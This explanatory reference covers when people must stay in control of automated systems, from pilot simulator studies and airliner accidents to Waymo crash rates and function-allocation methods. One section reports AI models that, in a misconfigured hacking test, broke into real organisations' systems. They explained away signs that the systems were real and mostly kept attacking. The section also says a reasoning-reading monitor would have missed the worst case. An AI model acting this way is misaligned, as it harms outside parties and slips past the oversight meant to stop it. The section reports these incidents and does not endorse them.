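Accident figures will also take a long time to show whether people are still needed. Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that, in a system with one fatal accident in ten million operations, the effect of a safety measure can take up to six years to appear. An airline that removed its pilots might not find out for years whether it had made a mistake.

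### Flying with fewer pilots

NASA and the FAA tried to measure the pilot's contribution in a simulator. *Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) summarises their 2017 report. Thirty-six airline pilots, in 18 crews, flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator from Denver to Albuquerque. In some runs, both pilots flew as a normal pair. In others, one pilot rested, cut off from the sights and sounds of the flight, and could return only after a delay. In the rest, one pilot flew alone. The researchers introduced six kinds of failure, including a fuel leak, unreliable airspeed readings and a rudder control that moved on its own.

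Every flight landed safely, regardless of crew size. But lone pilots had a higher workload during failures and dropped tasks when it became too much. They rated safety as unacceptable even on flights where nothing went wrong.

In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, Kramer, Etherington and colleagues report 18 runs with a hydraulic leak, six each for pairs of pilots, crews with one pilot resting, and lone pilots. Pairs took 0.9 minutes on average to start the correct checklist, while the other two groups averaged between 2.9 and 3.4 minutes. Most of the extra time for crews with a resting pilot came from the experiment's design, which kept that pilot away for two minutes. Lone pilots took longer because the failure could disconnect the autopilot and leave them flying by hand while they looked for the checklist. One lone pilot lost almost 2,000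 feet in 20 seconds before noticing. Another worked through checklists for nearly ten minutes while the aircraft descended 12,000 feet with nobody actively flying it.

Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure*, studied the loss of a generator. The table combines their results with a finding on unreliable airspeed that Sarter and colleagues report from the same research programme:

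| | Two pilots | One resting at first | One alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the correct generator checklist before landing | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Lost cabin pressure after the generator failure | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Noticed the airspeed warning light before a more obvious alarm | 67% | 56% | 33% |

The loss of cabin pressure is the result closest to an unforeseen event. After the generator failed, the aircraft's electrical system switched off equipment to save power, differently each time and without informing the pilots. Airlines don't usually teach how this system works. The units that pressurise the cabin tripped off at unpredictable moments. A warning light might follow, but its checklist did not tell pilots to reset the units, so the crews had to work out the connection themselves. Seven of the 18 crews failed to keep the cabin pressurised, and five of those seven never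 put on oxygen masks.

The 2017 report concludes that the human role is critical. Its data show that two pilots usually cope better than one in a cockpit designed for two, although with six runs per group, chance could have had a large effect on the results. The study did not compare crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Most of the failures also had a checklist, so designers had foreseen them.

A project at Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin addresses the premise more directly by comparing two groups of people. Developers try to anticipate events in a simulated process and write automation for them, while operators respond to the same events as they happen. The researchers vary each group's resources, such as the developers' time and information about the process. They chose not to compare people with machines because they consider such performance comparisons obsolete, given how fast control computers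 improve.

The university describes this question and method but gives no results. If developers with more time handle the events as well as operators do, that would be evidence that many "unforeseeable" situations could be foreseen with more development time. If extra time makes little difference, the case for an operator is stronger. The project expects both approaches to have limits, since developers cannot consider every combination of disturbances and operators cannot always act as quickly and accurately as the process requires.

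### The record of cars without drivers

Road traffic offers something that aviation lacks, a long record of machines working without a human at the controls. Waymo reports that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, adjusted for where its cars drive:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
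|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes with serious injuries, where human drivers would have had about 58. The gap is widest at intersections, where the cars had 15 injury crashes between vehicles against an expected 404. It is narrower for rear-end collisions, with 88 against an expected 169.

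The company did the analysis itself, though it used crash reports that the US government requires and publishes. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had a similar result. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. Rates matter more than totals here. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that the company's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while the number per mile fell.

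City streets are full of events that no programmer listed in advance. Nobody knows how many of them Waymo's cars met in 271 million miles, but they caused at most about 182 injury crashes, because that was the total from all causes. Human drivers would have had more than 1,000. On this evidence, a passenger doesn't need a driver in the front seat to handle unforeseen events.

The limit applies to surprises that affect one car at a time. A fault or shortage that affects the whole fleet on the same day, the kind of event that worries Schutte, may be too rare to have shown up in the average. The San Francisco blackout, when requests from the cars overwhelmed Waymo's staff, came close to being such an event. A stopped car that blocks a fire engine doesn't affect Waymo's figures, because it doesn't count as a crash.

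### AI when the plan fails

In 2015, Schutte wrote that 40 years of research on machine intelligence had failed to reproduce the abilities an exception handler needs: creativity, adaptability, flexibility and the capacity to carry out unusual, unplanned tasks. He called these abilities uniquely human, but his description of what machines can do is now out of date.

Some evidence that AI models can improvise comes from failures during testing. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, published an assessment of four incidents during tests of its models' hacking skills. According to the test instructions, the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them, and they broke into real systems belonging to other organisations. In each run, a single model worked alone for between roughly 10 and 34 hours. When one approach failed, the model could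 devise another that nobody had planned for it.

The models did badly at recognising what kind of situation they were in. One explained away strong evidence that its surroundings were real. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer evidence, it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model realised partway through that the systems were real and stopped at once, but in most reruns it continued the attack. A third knew that its target was a real company and assumed, almost without question, that the exercise allowed the attack. Anthropic describes the common faults as biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

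An exception handler has to notice that the plan no longer applies before improvising a new one. Schutte imagines a pilot who says, "I have a bad feeling about this", and turns away from danger early. The models had the skill to improvise but used it to continue with their original task. People might not have done better, since nobody put human testers through the same faulty exercise, and the TransAsia crew also acted on a wrong picture of events. The models' tendency to continue may be shrinking. In a simulated copy of the most serious incident, the model responsible took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the newer models always stated first that the environment was simulated, which was true.

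The incidents strongly support the claim that designs are incomplete. Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added such tests and thinks other gaps probably remain.

They also show that having people in an organisation helps little if none of them can intervene. Anthropic found the incidents by searching its records afterwards, and it found one from January 2026 only in August. Its remedies include isolating the tests properly and using automatic monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen. In trials, these monitors reliably caught the behaviours. Another type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the most serious case because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real.

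### Where the premise still holds

Unforeseen situations will keep arising in all of these systems. Whether a person should handle them depends partly on how much time there is. Inagaki notes that a collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds before impact, while a pilot warned of high ground ahead has 20 to 30 seconds. Some combat aircraft therefore carry a system that warns the pilot of a collision with the ground and flies the escape manoeuvre itself if the pilot doesn't respond. A machine is often better at handling emergencies that last seconds, even if its designers foresaw only some of them.

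The need for people also depends on whether the system can stop safely. A self-driving taxi that encounters something it cannot interpret can usually pull over and wait, so unforeseen situations no longer justify a driver in each car on the streets where Waymo has built its record. They do justify having people who watch over the fleet and can act on many cars at once, because a thousand taxis stopping together create a new emergency. Remote staff already do some of this work.

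For AI agents, the case for involving a person is strongest when an action has effects outside the system that nobody can undo. The person's main task in these cases is to notice when the situation has changed and stop the work, since the agent may already be better at working out what to do next. This requires someone to follow the work as it happens, because a person who reads the records a month later is too late to stop it.

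The premise is most convincing for airliners. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, a single software fault can affect every aircraft of its type, and crews in several of the accidents above had enough minutes to think. The evidence is a set of remarkable cases and a simulator study of crew size, which doesn't establish how often pilots save a flight that a machine would lose. But there is also no record of passenger jets flying without pilots to compare with Waymo's 271 million miles, so an airline that removed pilots now would be replacing a very low, known accident rate with an unknown one. Holbrook and Null warn that designers who remove people without first understanding what they contribute introduce unknown risks.

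## What must a person keep doing to be able to take over?

Suppose an airline accepts Schutte's view and states that its pilots are there to handle emergencies nobody planned for. Sooner or later, one of them will take over from the automation, either by choice or because it has stopped. The airline has to decide what that pilot should be doing in the years when this doesn't happen.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why it is difficult for a person to take over from automation. It deals mostly with industrial process plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left operators to watch the equipment and step in if it failed. Bainbridge argued that stepping in is "only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone who has been running the process all along. Her paper reports no experiment, and later research supports some of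 its arguments much better than others.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Norman Mackworth's vigilance studies, published in 1950, showed that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Bainbridge concluded that automatic alarms must do the basic monitoring. But then someone has to notice when an alarm has failed, and an operator who has had months of reliable alarms won't be looking. Managers often tried to force operators to pay attention by making them keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

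She also saw that even an attentive operator can't check a control computer's decisions as it makes them, because companies install these computers to decide faster than a person and take more into account. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company automated the decisions because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is hard to see why anyone should trust the operator's judgment of the results.

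Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, measured how well people catch an automatic monitor's failures. Twenty-four adults steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while software monitored four gauges, which showed 16 faults every ten minutes. The participants knew that the software would miss some faults and that they had to catch those themselves. For one group, the software caught the same number in every ten-minute block, 14 of the 16 for some people and 9 for others. For the other group, the number alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block.

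The people whose software kept changing were soon catching more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed. Those with unchanging software did significantly worse in every block after the first. When the researchers switched off the automatic monitoring for the last 20 minutes, the second group improved but did not catch up with the first.

The reliability of the unchanging software made no difference, at least within this range. People who had seen it miss seven faults every ten minutes did no better than people who had seen it miss two. Its consistency seems to have lulled them. Researchers call this state complacency, which sounds like a character flaw, but the experiment suggests something more ordinary.

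In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported two experiments with 40 people, in which the effect appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however the software behaved. They could monitor, but stopped doing it well when other work competed for their attention. Sessions lasted 30 minutes, so the results don't contradict Mackworth, and they are little evidence of how well people monitor in the ninth hour of a night flight. Real automation also fails on far fewer than one in eight faults. The 1992 report suggests that the same complacency could do harm even at 99 per cent reliability, but the experiment did not test reliability that high.

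Competing work can also make it harder for drivers to take over. *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) describes a simulator experiment in which the automated driving stopped without warning. In one drive, participants read words on roadside signs, which kept their eyes on the road. In the other, they also searched for arrows on a screen near the gear lever. With the extra task, they took longer to regain control and left their lane more often, and their eyes moved erratically between the road and the dashboard.

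It is less clear how much drivers look away from the road in practice. Some studies of partly automated cars found that drivers looked away much more with the system on, and others did not. Because of these mixed findings, Vasta and Biondi (2025) set out to combine the studies in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*.

### Hands and heads

An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few small adjustments, and it settles quickly, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Bainbridge warned that experienced operators who spend years only watching may turn back into beginners. They would then have trouble telling whether an odd reading came from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. They would also need more skill than normal, since a person usually has to take over because something is wrong.

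Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested how well 16 airline pilots flew by hand in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, but only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) off. They still flew well by hand. On arrival at an unfamiliar airport with both aids off, they missed one of 48 course assignments and seven of 48 speed assignments. With the autopilot on, they missed no course assignments and four speed assignments, a difference that could easily be chance. Hand-flying was less accurate after an abandoned landing, when a lot happens at once. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, pilots missed 12 of 32 speed targets.

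The pilots did much worse when they had to work out the navigation themselves. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer, which stores the route and moves on to each next point by itself, and had them navigate by radio beacon. All 16 had learned this in training, but none still practised it. They remembered how to work the equipment, and 15 tuned the beacon correctly, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged where the point for abandoning the approach was, six then took the wrong heading, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

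The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, having secretly disabled the system that would normally announce them:

| Hidden fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator off | 15 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 flew until the stall warning went off |

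Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was odd, but far fewer worked out what it was in time to prevent the consequences. After the stall warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added power, and half the group set off the warning at least four times. Pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers only a few familiar failures.

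About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent with all the automation off. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots keep their skills if they follow the flight while the automation is flying. They may be right, but with 16 pilots the true correlation for navigation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and pilots who find navigation hard may simply let their minds wander more.

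No one measured how well these 16 pilots had navigated before they moved to automated aircraft, so the claim that they had lost a skill depends partly on an older study that did measure skill beforehand. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. They had kept their hand-eye skills but lost their grasp of procedures. Together, the two studies suggest that Bainbridge worried too much about operators' manual skills but was right about their knowledge.

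She expected the problem to grow with each generation of operators. Most of the people supervising automated plants in 1983 had previously run them by hand, and she suspected that the plants depended on skills later operators would never acquire.

Recent experiments with AI assistants are relevant here because many of their participants are still learning the work. *The generative paradox* (Trifonov and Levit, 2026) brings several of them together. In four experiments by Wu and colleagues with 3,562 people, AI improved the work people produced with it, but the gains did not consistently last when they worked alone. In a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues, students with unrestricted access to AI did better at mathematics while they had it and worse without it. Safeguards designed with input from teachers prevented most of the loss. In a 2026 preprint, Shen and Tamkin gave some software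 developers an AI assistant while they learned an unfamiliar programming library. On average, those developers understood the library less well afterwards and were worse at reading and debugging code.

Trifonov and Levit distinguish losing a skill from never acquiring it and from showing no change in unaided performance. Most of these experiments concern people's failure to learn over short periods, so they support the worry that future operators won't acquire skills more than the worry that today's operators will lose theirs. They don't show that AI help is harmful in general, since a carefully designed AI tutor produced large gains in undergraduate physics.

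Operators may also be unreliable at reporting when they are out of practice. In two studies with 698 people, Fernandes and colleagues found that participants solved logic problems more accurately with AI help but greatly overestimated how well they had done.

### Knowing the present state

A pilot may have every skill and still not know what the aircraft is doing. Bainbridge pointed out that operators carry predictions and decisions they have already made about what to do next, rather than raw readings, in their heads, and these take time to build. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has lost track of what the automation is doing, and why, is out of the loop, and an emergency does not allow half an hour to catch up.

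Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it. The readings stay normal until the automation can no longer correct for the fault, and then the operator takes over a process that is already far out of balance. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", and thought they should not imitate the gradual decline in performance that people show under strain.

A short time away from manual control may do little harm. In another experiment in the 1992 report, 18 young adults repeatedly did all three flight tasks by hand for ten minutes, then had one task automated for ten minutes, then did all three by hand again for ten. Their performance was not noticeably worse when they took the task back. While a task was automated, however, they noticed at most half of the small irregularities that the researchers had built into it. They could resume a simple task without having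 followed it closely, but a pilot who takes over an airliner with a hidden fault needs to know what happened in the previous ten minutes.

For failures that develop within seconds, as they can in certain nuclear reactors, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. She concluded that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Other failures leave a little more time, but not the several minutes a person needs to work out what is happening. Operators may then be able to gain time with responses they have rehearsed until they can perform them without thinking, which requires frequent practice in a realistic simulator.

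### The hardest cases are the ones left

Engineers automate the parts of a job they understand best. The operator keeps the parts that nobody could specify, and no longer does the easier work that used to supply cues. Knee and Schryver cite Crossman's research on process control, which found that automation reduced operators' routine work and made their decisions considerably more complicated.

This helps to explain why Roth's technicians did worse as passive helpers of an expert system. Roth noted the irony that companies often justify automation by pointing to human incompetence, then need the same people to step in when the machine fails. The study compared ways of working with the program, so it does not show that technicians would have done better without it. But it is evidence against a design that keeps people passive and expects them to think when the program gets stuck.

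Woods described the thinking behind such designs in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985). Engineers concentrated on building an expert machine, then used the human to carry data to it and filter out its bad answers. In one example, a program lays out an electronic circuit but leaves five wires unconnected, and the engineer must fix them. The engineer doesn't know why the program put anything where it did, so has to rethink the entire problem, and connecting the five wires can be as much work as laying out the whole circuit.

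Woods also doubted that people in this position can really overrule the machine. If the consequences of wrongly overruling it are serious enough, they will accept whatever it produces, even though they remain responsible for the outcome.

Written procedures aren't enough to prepare a person to take over, because they don't cover the situations that the automation can't handle. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

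### Does more automation make takeovers worse?

If these arguments are right, people should cope worse with a failure the more the automation had been doing for them. The 2014 meta-analysis that Jamieson and Skraaning criticise examined this across 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Automation counted as greater if it did more of a given stage of the work or extended to later stages, from gathering information to interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The researchers correlated degree with results on a scale from −1 to +1:

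| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The pattern is nicknamed the "lumberjack effect" because the taller the tree, the farther it falls. It looked strongest where automation went from interpreting information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that compared automation across this change, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. That figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because only two of the six measured performance after a failure, and the same three researchers ran both. The correlations also use ranks, so they show how consistently people did worse but not how much worse.

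The shortage of experienced participants matters especially for takeovers. Of the five studies without students that Jamieson and Skraaning compare, only one measured performance after an automation failure. It tested air traffic controllers and found no effect. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own nuclear experiment, automating procedures further left the operators' workload unchanged and improved their situation awareness, although the meta-analysis would predict a decline in awareness.

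Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack prediction with expert operators and realistic tasks in a full nuclear control-room simulator, and did not find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who included three of the four researchers behind the meta-analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). They argued that features of the simulation and its measures limited what the study could show. Jamieson and Skraaning maintained their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020).

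From the laboratory work, it is fairly safe to conclude that people with a few hours' training on a simple task do worse after the automation fails if it had been choosing their actions. For experts in real control rooms, the size of the effect is unknown and may be zero. Experts already have years of knowledge when they enter an experiment, and a plant has so many automatic devices that losing one may not leave a crew helpless. But a study that finds no effect is weak evidence that none exists unless the study was large enough, and the failure demanding enough, to reveal one.

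Neither kind of experiment can show how ten years of automation affect an operator's knowledge, because each lasts only hours or days. A nuclear crew might pass every such test today using skills that the next crew won't have. A designer who needs people to be able to take over still has reason to leave them some of the decisions, as the meta-analysis recommends, but should treat this as a precaution rather than a proven law.

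### Would a busier person do better?

Schutte relies on a familiar upside-down U curve from psychology, in which people perform poorly when drowsy, best at some middle level of arousal, and poorly again when frantic. By this account, an automated flight would keep pilots close to drowsy for hours and then, in an emergency, make them frantic.

The curve is named after Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, who studied learning in mice, not arousal. In 1908, they taught mice to enter a white box and avoid a black one by giving them an electric shock when they chose wrongly. They varied the strength of the shock and the difficulty of telling the boxes apart. Stronger shocks made the mice learn faster when the difference was obvious, but a medium shock worked best when it was harder to see. They used only a handful of mice for each combination. In the 1950s, psychologists began to interpret "shock" as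 arousal and "learning" as performance, and the result became a law about people at work.

The curve relating arousal to performance adds little to the common knowledge that people perform badly when half asleep or panicking. It doesn't help a designer find the level in between at which people perform best. Heart rate, skin response and people's own reports are all used to measure arousal, but they don't always agree. Without an agreed measure, a researcher can explain any poor performance afterwards as too little arousal or too much.

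The monitoring experiments also fit badly with a simple version of the idea. People who only watched the gauges caught more failures than people who also steered and managed fuel. Other studies that Bainbridge cites had mixed results. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single variable better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots with an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, probably because the autopilot freed them to think.

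The kind of work a person does seems to matter more than how busy they are. A crossword would keep a pilot awake, but the pilot would learn nothing about the fuel from it. Choosing the route, or checking that the fuel will last, might keep them awake and also prepare them to take over. This is a better argument for Schutte's view than the curve is.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, with two co-pilots at the controls and the captain on a rest break. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic control of engine power disconnected too. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, described what happened next in its 2012 final report.

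The aircraft was still flying normally, and the airspeed readings were wrong for only about a minute. The pilots needed to hold a known nose angle and power setting until the readings were correct again. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people aboard died.

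More time might not have saved them, because they did not understand what was happening. They never identified the stall, even though a warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Later the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected it as invalid, and the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed became valid again and the warning returned, so the information the pilots most needed came in a form that made the correct response seem wrong.

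The co-pilots also lacked practice. Neither had trained in flying by hand at high altitude or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there. They first had to do this at night and in cloud, after the loss of the airspeed readings had changed how the controls behaved and removed the protection that normally prevents an Airbus from stalling.

The two men may not have been unusually bad pilots. In a simulator test by Casner and colleagues, 15 of the 16 pilots also followed false airspeed readings until the stall warning went off, even though they knew they were being tested. Most of them did then lower the nose, however, and the BEA reviewed earlier cases in which other Airbus crews lost their airspeed readings in cruise and kept control. People can manage this takeover, but it was unwise to count on every crew managing it without practice.

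### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the nose pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so if that sensor was faulty, the software could push the nose down in normal flight, and do so again five seconds after the pilots stopped correcting it. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people.

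In its safety assessment, Boeing considered the possibility that MCAS would activate by mistake. It assumed that pilots would notice and promptly correct the problem, if necessary by cutting power to the motor that moves the tail, and it relied on that response in judging the system safe. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the unwanted movement alone, without simulating the faulty sensor that would cause it. In the real flights, the same sensor also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots had several apparent problems to sort out at once.

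A US House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Airline pilots were in a worse position, because Boeing had not explained MCAS in their manual.

The Lion Air crew countered the software more than 20 times without finding out what was moving the tail. The day before, another crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft, cut the power to the motor and landed safely. That crew had a third pilot in the cockpit, as the crews of several flights in the previous section did.

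Even a crew with the right information could lack the means to act on it. Boeing had told pilots which procedure to use before the second crash, and the Ethiopian crew did cut power to the motor that moves the tail. They then had to move the tail with a hand wheel, but the aircraft was flying very fast, with the engines still at takeoff power, and they couldn't turn the wheel against the force of the air. They restored power, apparently to use the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

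Before the aircraft returned to service, US regulators required MCAS to compare two sensors, to activate only once per event and never to push harder than pilots could pull back. They also required simulator training. These changes reduced how often pilots would have to take over and improved their chances of succeeding when they did.

### What a takeover requires

A designer who relies on someone to take over should be able to show that the person has five things. Having more of one can sometimes make up for having less of another. For example, a plant operator with half an hour has time to work out what the process is doing, but a pilot with ten seconds must already know what the aircraft is doing. The checks in the table are this reference's own suggestions.

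| Requirement | What the person must have | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Current awareness | An up-to-date picture of the system and what it will do next | Pause a simulation without warning and ask |
| Practised skill | Recent practice in diagnosing and deciding as well as handling the controls | Introduce a fault the person has not rehearsed |
| Time | Long enough to notice, understand and act before the damage is irreversible | Time ordinary operators who don't expect the fault, with every alarm it would set off |
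| Information | Signs that show what has failed and what the automation was doing about it | See whether operators identify the fault, including when sensors are wrong |
| Authority | Permission and physical means to stop or overpower the automation | Try the override at the highest speed or load at which someone might need it |

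## How does a stated purpose decide which functions the human keeps?

The work pilots do while nothing is wrong gives them much of what they need to take over from automation, so a designer who wants them ready has to choose that work deliberately. Schutte published a procedure for choosing it in 2015, when NASA was studying whether one pilot could fly a large passenger jet alone. He argued that a lone pilot is a scarce resource, which an airline would waste if it simply automated the second pilot's job. The 2017 version, *How to make the most of your human*, keeps the same order of steps but no longer limits them to single-pilot flying.

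### From purpose to functions

The designer first asks why a human is aboard at all. Schutte distinguishes this from asking what a human could do or does best. His answer is that the airline pilot is there to handle exceptions.

Before assigning any functions, the designer works out what the human needs to serve the stated purpose, including information, control, authority, and a suitable physical and mental state. For example, someone whose purpose is to handle exceptions on an aircraft has to know where it is and how it is configured, be able to move the controls, have permission to leave the planned route, and be awake. The designer also lists the conditions in which people do this job badly.

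Once the purpose is stated, the designer first gives the human the functions that are part of it. For example, the pilot decides what to do about a fault that no checklist covers, because that is the reason for having a pilot. The designer then rates the functions that would help the pilot know, control or decide what the purpose requires, and provisionally gives the pilot the most helpful ones. The list of helpful functions is very long for an airline pilot, because an emergency may call for almost any task in the cockpit.

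This draft will probably give one person too much to do, as Schutte expects. The designer looks through it for functions where an ordinary pilot would get tired, forget something or run out of attention, and splits each of those functions into smaller parts. The pilot keeps the parts that contribute most to the purpose, and the automation performs or shares the others. The designer reviews every function in the draft this way and checks each decision against the purpose.

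Schutte wants the designer to identify what only humans can contribute, which still requires comparing them with machines. But he makes the comparison once, for the purpose as a whole, so a smoother autopilot gives the designer no reason to take work away from the pilot. If a machine handled unforeseen emergencies better than people, however, the pilot would no longer be needed as an exception handler, and the airline would have to either give its pilots a different purpose or stop using them.

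### The pilot makes the turns

Schutte applies the procedure to flying by hand. Hand flying helps the pilot a great deal to keep track of where the aircraft is and what it is doing, so Schutte provisionally assigns that task to the pilot. A designer using the Fitts list would never consider this, because an autopilot flies better.

The draft soon fails because a pilot who steers for hours gets tired, may forget to level off at the right altitude, and has little attention left for anything else. Schutte therefore splits the job into holding a course and changing it. The pilot learns little from an hour of holding the same course, but each change of heading or altitude is an occasion to think about where the aircraft is going. He has the pilot make the major changes and the automation hold the course in between. "Course" here includes altitude, airspeed, departures, approaches and the procedure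 after an abandoned landing.

People often forget to make a change at the right moment, so the automation tracks when each change is due and reminds the pilot.

Schutte compares today's pilot to a goalkeeper whose team hardly ever lets the ball past midfield. The goalkeeper gets bored and is likely to be caught off guard. In his plan, the pilot moves to midfield to play alongside the automation. The automation, which doesn't get bored, also keeps goal by stopping ordinary mistakes, such as a forgotten turn or a wrong switch.

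He also wants automation that never disengages on its own, but warns the pilot that it is having difficulty and keeps flying until the pilot takes over. This would work well for an autopilot that is gradually reaching its limits as ice builds up on the wings. It is harder when the automation loses data it needs to fly, as happened on Air France 447. The autopilot would then need a safe way to fly without airspeed readings, perhaps by holding the nose angle and power setting that the pilots should have held.

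Airlines could adopt parts of the plan in existing aircraft. The flight management computer would announce each course change, and the pilot would disconnect the autopilot, make the change by hand and reconnect it for the next leg. Schutte expects this to also preserve hand-flying skill. But the airline pilots tested by Casner and colleagues still flew well by hand and had much more trouble working out where they were, so what the computer announces matters a lot. The pilot can follow a new heading without knowing the aircraft's position, but has to work out the heading if the computer only announces that a turn is due.

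Airliners already have one small arrangement of this kind. Whenever a controller clears pilots to an altitude, they must dial it into a panel, even when the flight management computer is guiding the aircraft. Johnson explains in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies* that this setting reminds the pilot of the limit and stops the automation from descending below it.

### An example with numbers

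In an example invented for this reference, figures included, a designer rates the workload of five cockpit functions and judges that a pilot will stay alert and still cope if the total is between 3 and 6.

| Function | Workload | Comparison allocation | Everything by hand | Purpose-based allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding course | 4 | – | 4 | – |
| Making turns | 2 | – | 2 | 2 |
| Remembering turns | 2 | – | 2 | 1 (shared) |
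| Choosing a diversion airport | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Watching engines | 3 | – | 3 | – |
| **Pilot's total** | | **1** | **12** | **4** |

Dividing functions by comparing human and machine abilities leaves the pilot only the choice of a diversion airport, which is too little work to keep anyone alert. Doing everything by hand raises the pilot's workload to twice the upper limit.

In purpose-based allocation, the designer first gives the pilot the diversion decision (1), because the pilot is aboard to make that kind of decision. Choosing well requires knowing where the aircraft is, so the pilot also makes the turns (2), for a total of 3. Remembering the turns helps too, because a pilot who has the next turn in mind is thinking ahead. If the pilot did all the remembering, the total would be 5, which is still acceptable, but the designer splits the task between pilot and automation because people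 forget turns even when they have time to spare. The pilot keeps track of the next turn, and the automation gives a reminder if the pilot hasn't started it. The pilot's half counts as 1, so the total is 4.

Holding the course as well would bring the total to 8. Watching the engines would bring it to 7, and people are bad at watching a display that rarely changes, so the automation does it. But a pilot choosing a diversion airport needs to know how the engines are behaving, so the automation must show slow trends as well as sound alarms. A person sometimes needs the information a function produces without needing to perform it.

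The acceptable workload range rules out some plans, and the designer uses the purpose to choose among the rest. Choosing the diversion and watching the engines also adds up to a workload of 4, the same as this plan, but a pilot with those two functions would know much less about where the aircraft was going.

### How much depends on the ratings

Another designer might rate the same functions differently. This table shows what would happen to the purpose-based plan if one figure changed and the others stayed the same:

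| Change | Total for the plan | What the designer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Making turns rises from 2 to 5 | 7, too much | Let the automation do all the remembering, for a total of 6 |
| Watching engines falls from 3 to 1 | 4 | Have the pilot watch the engines too, for a total of 5 |
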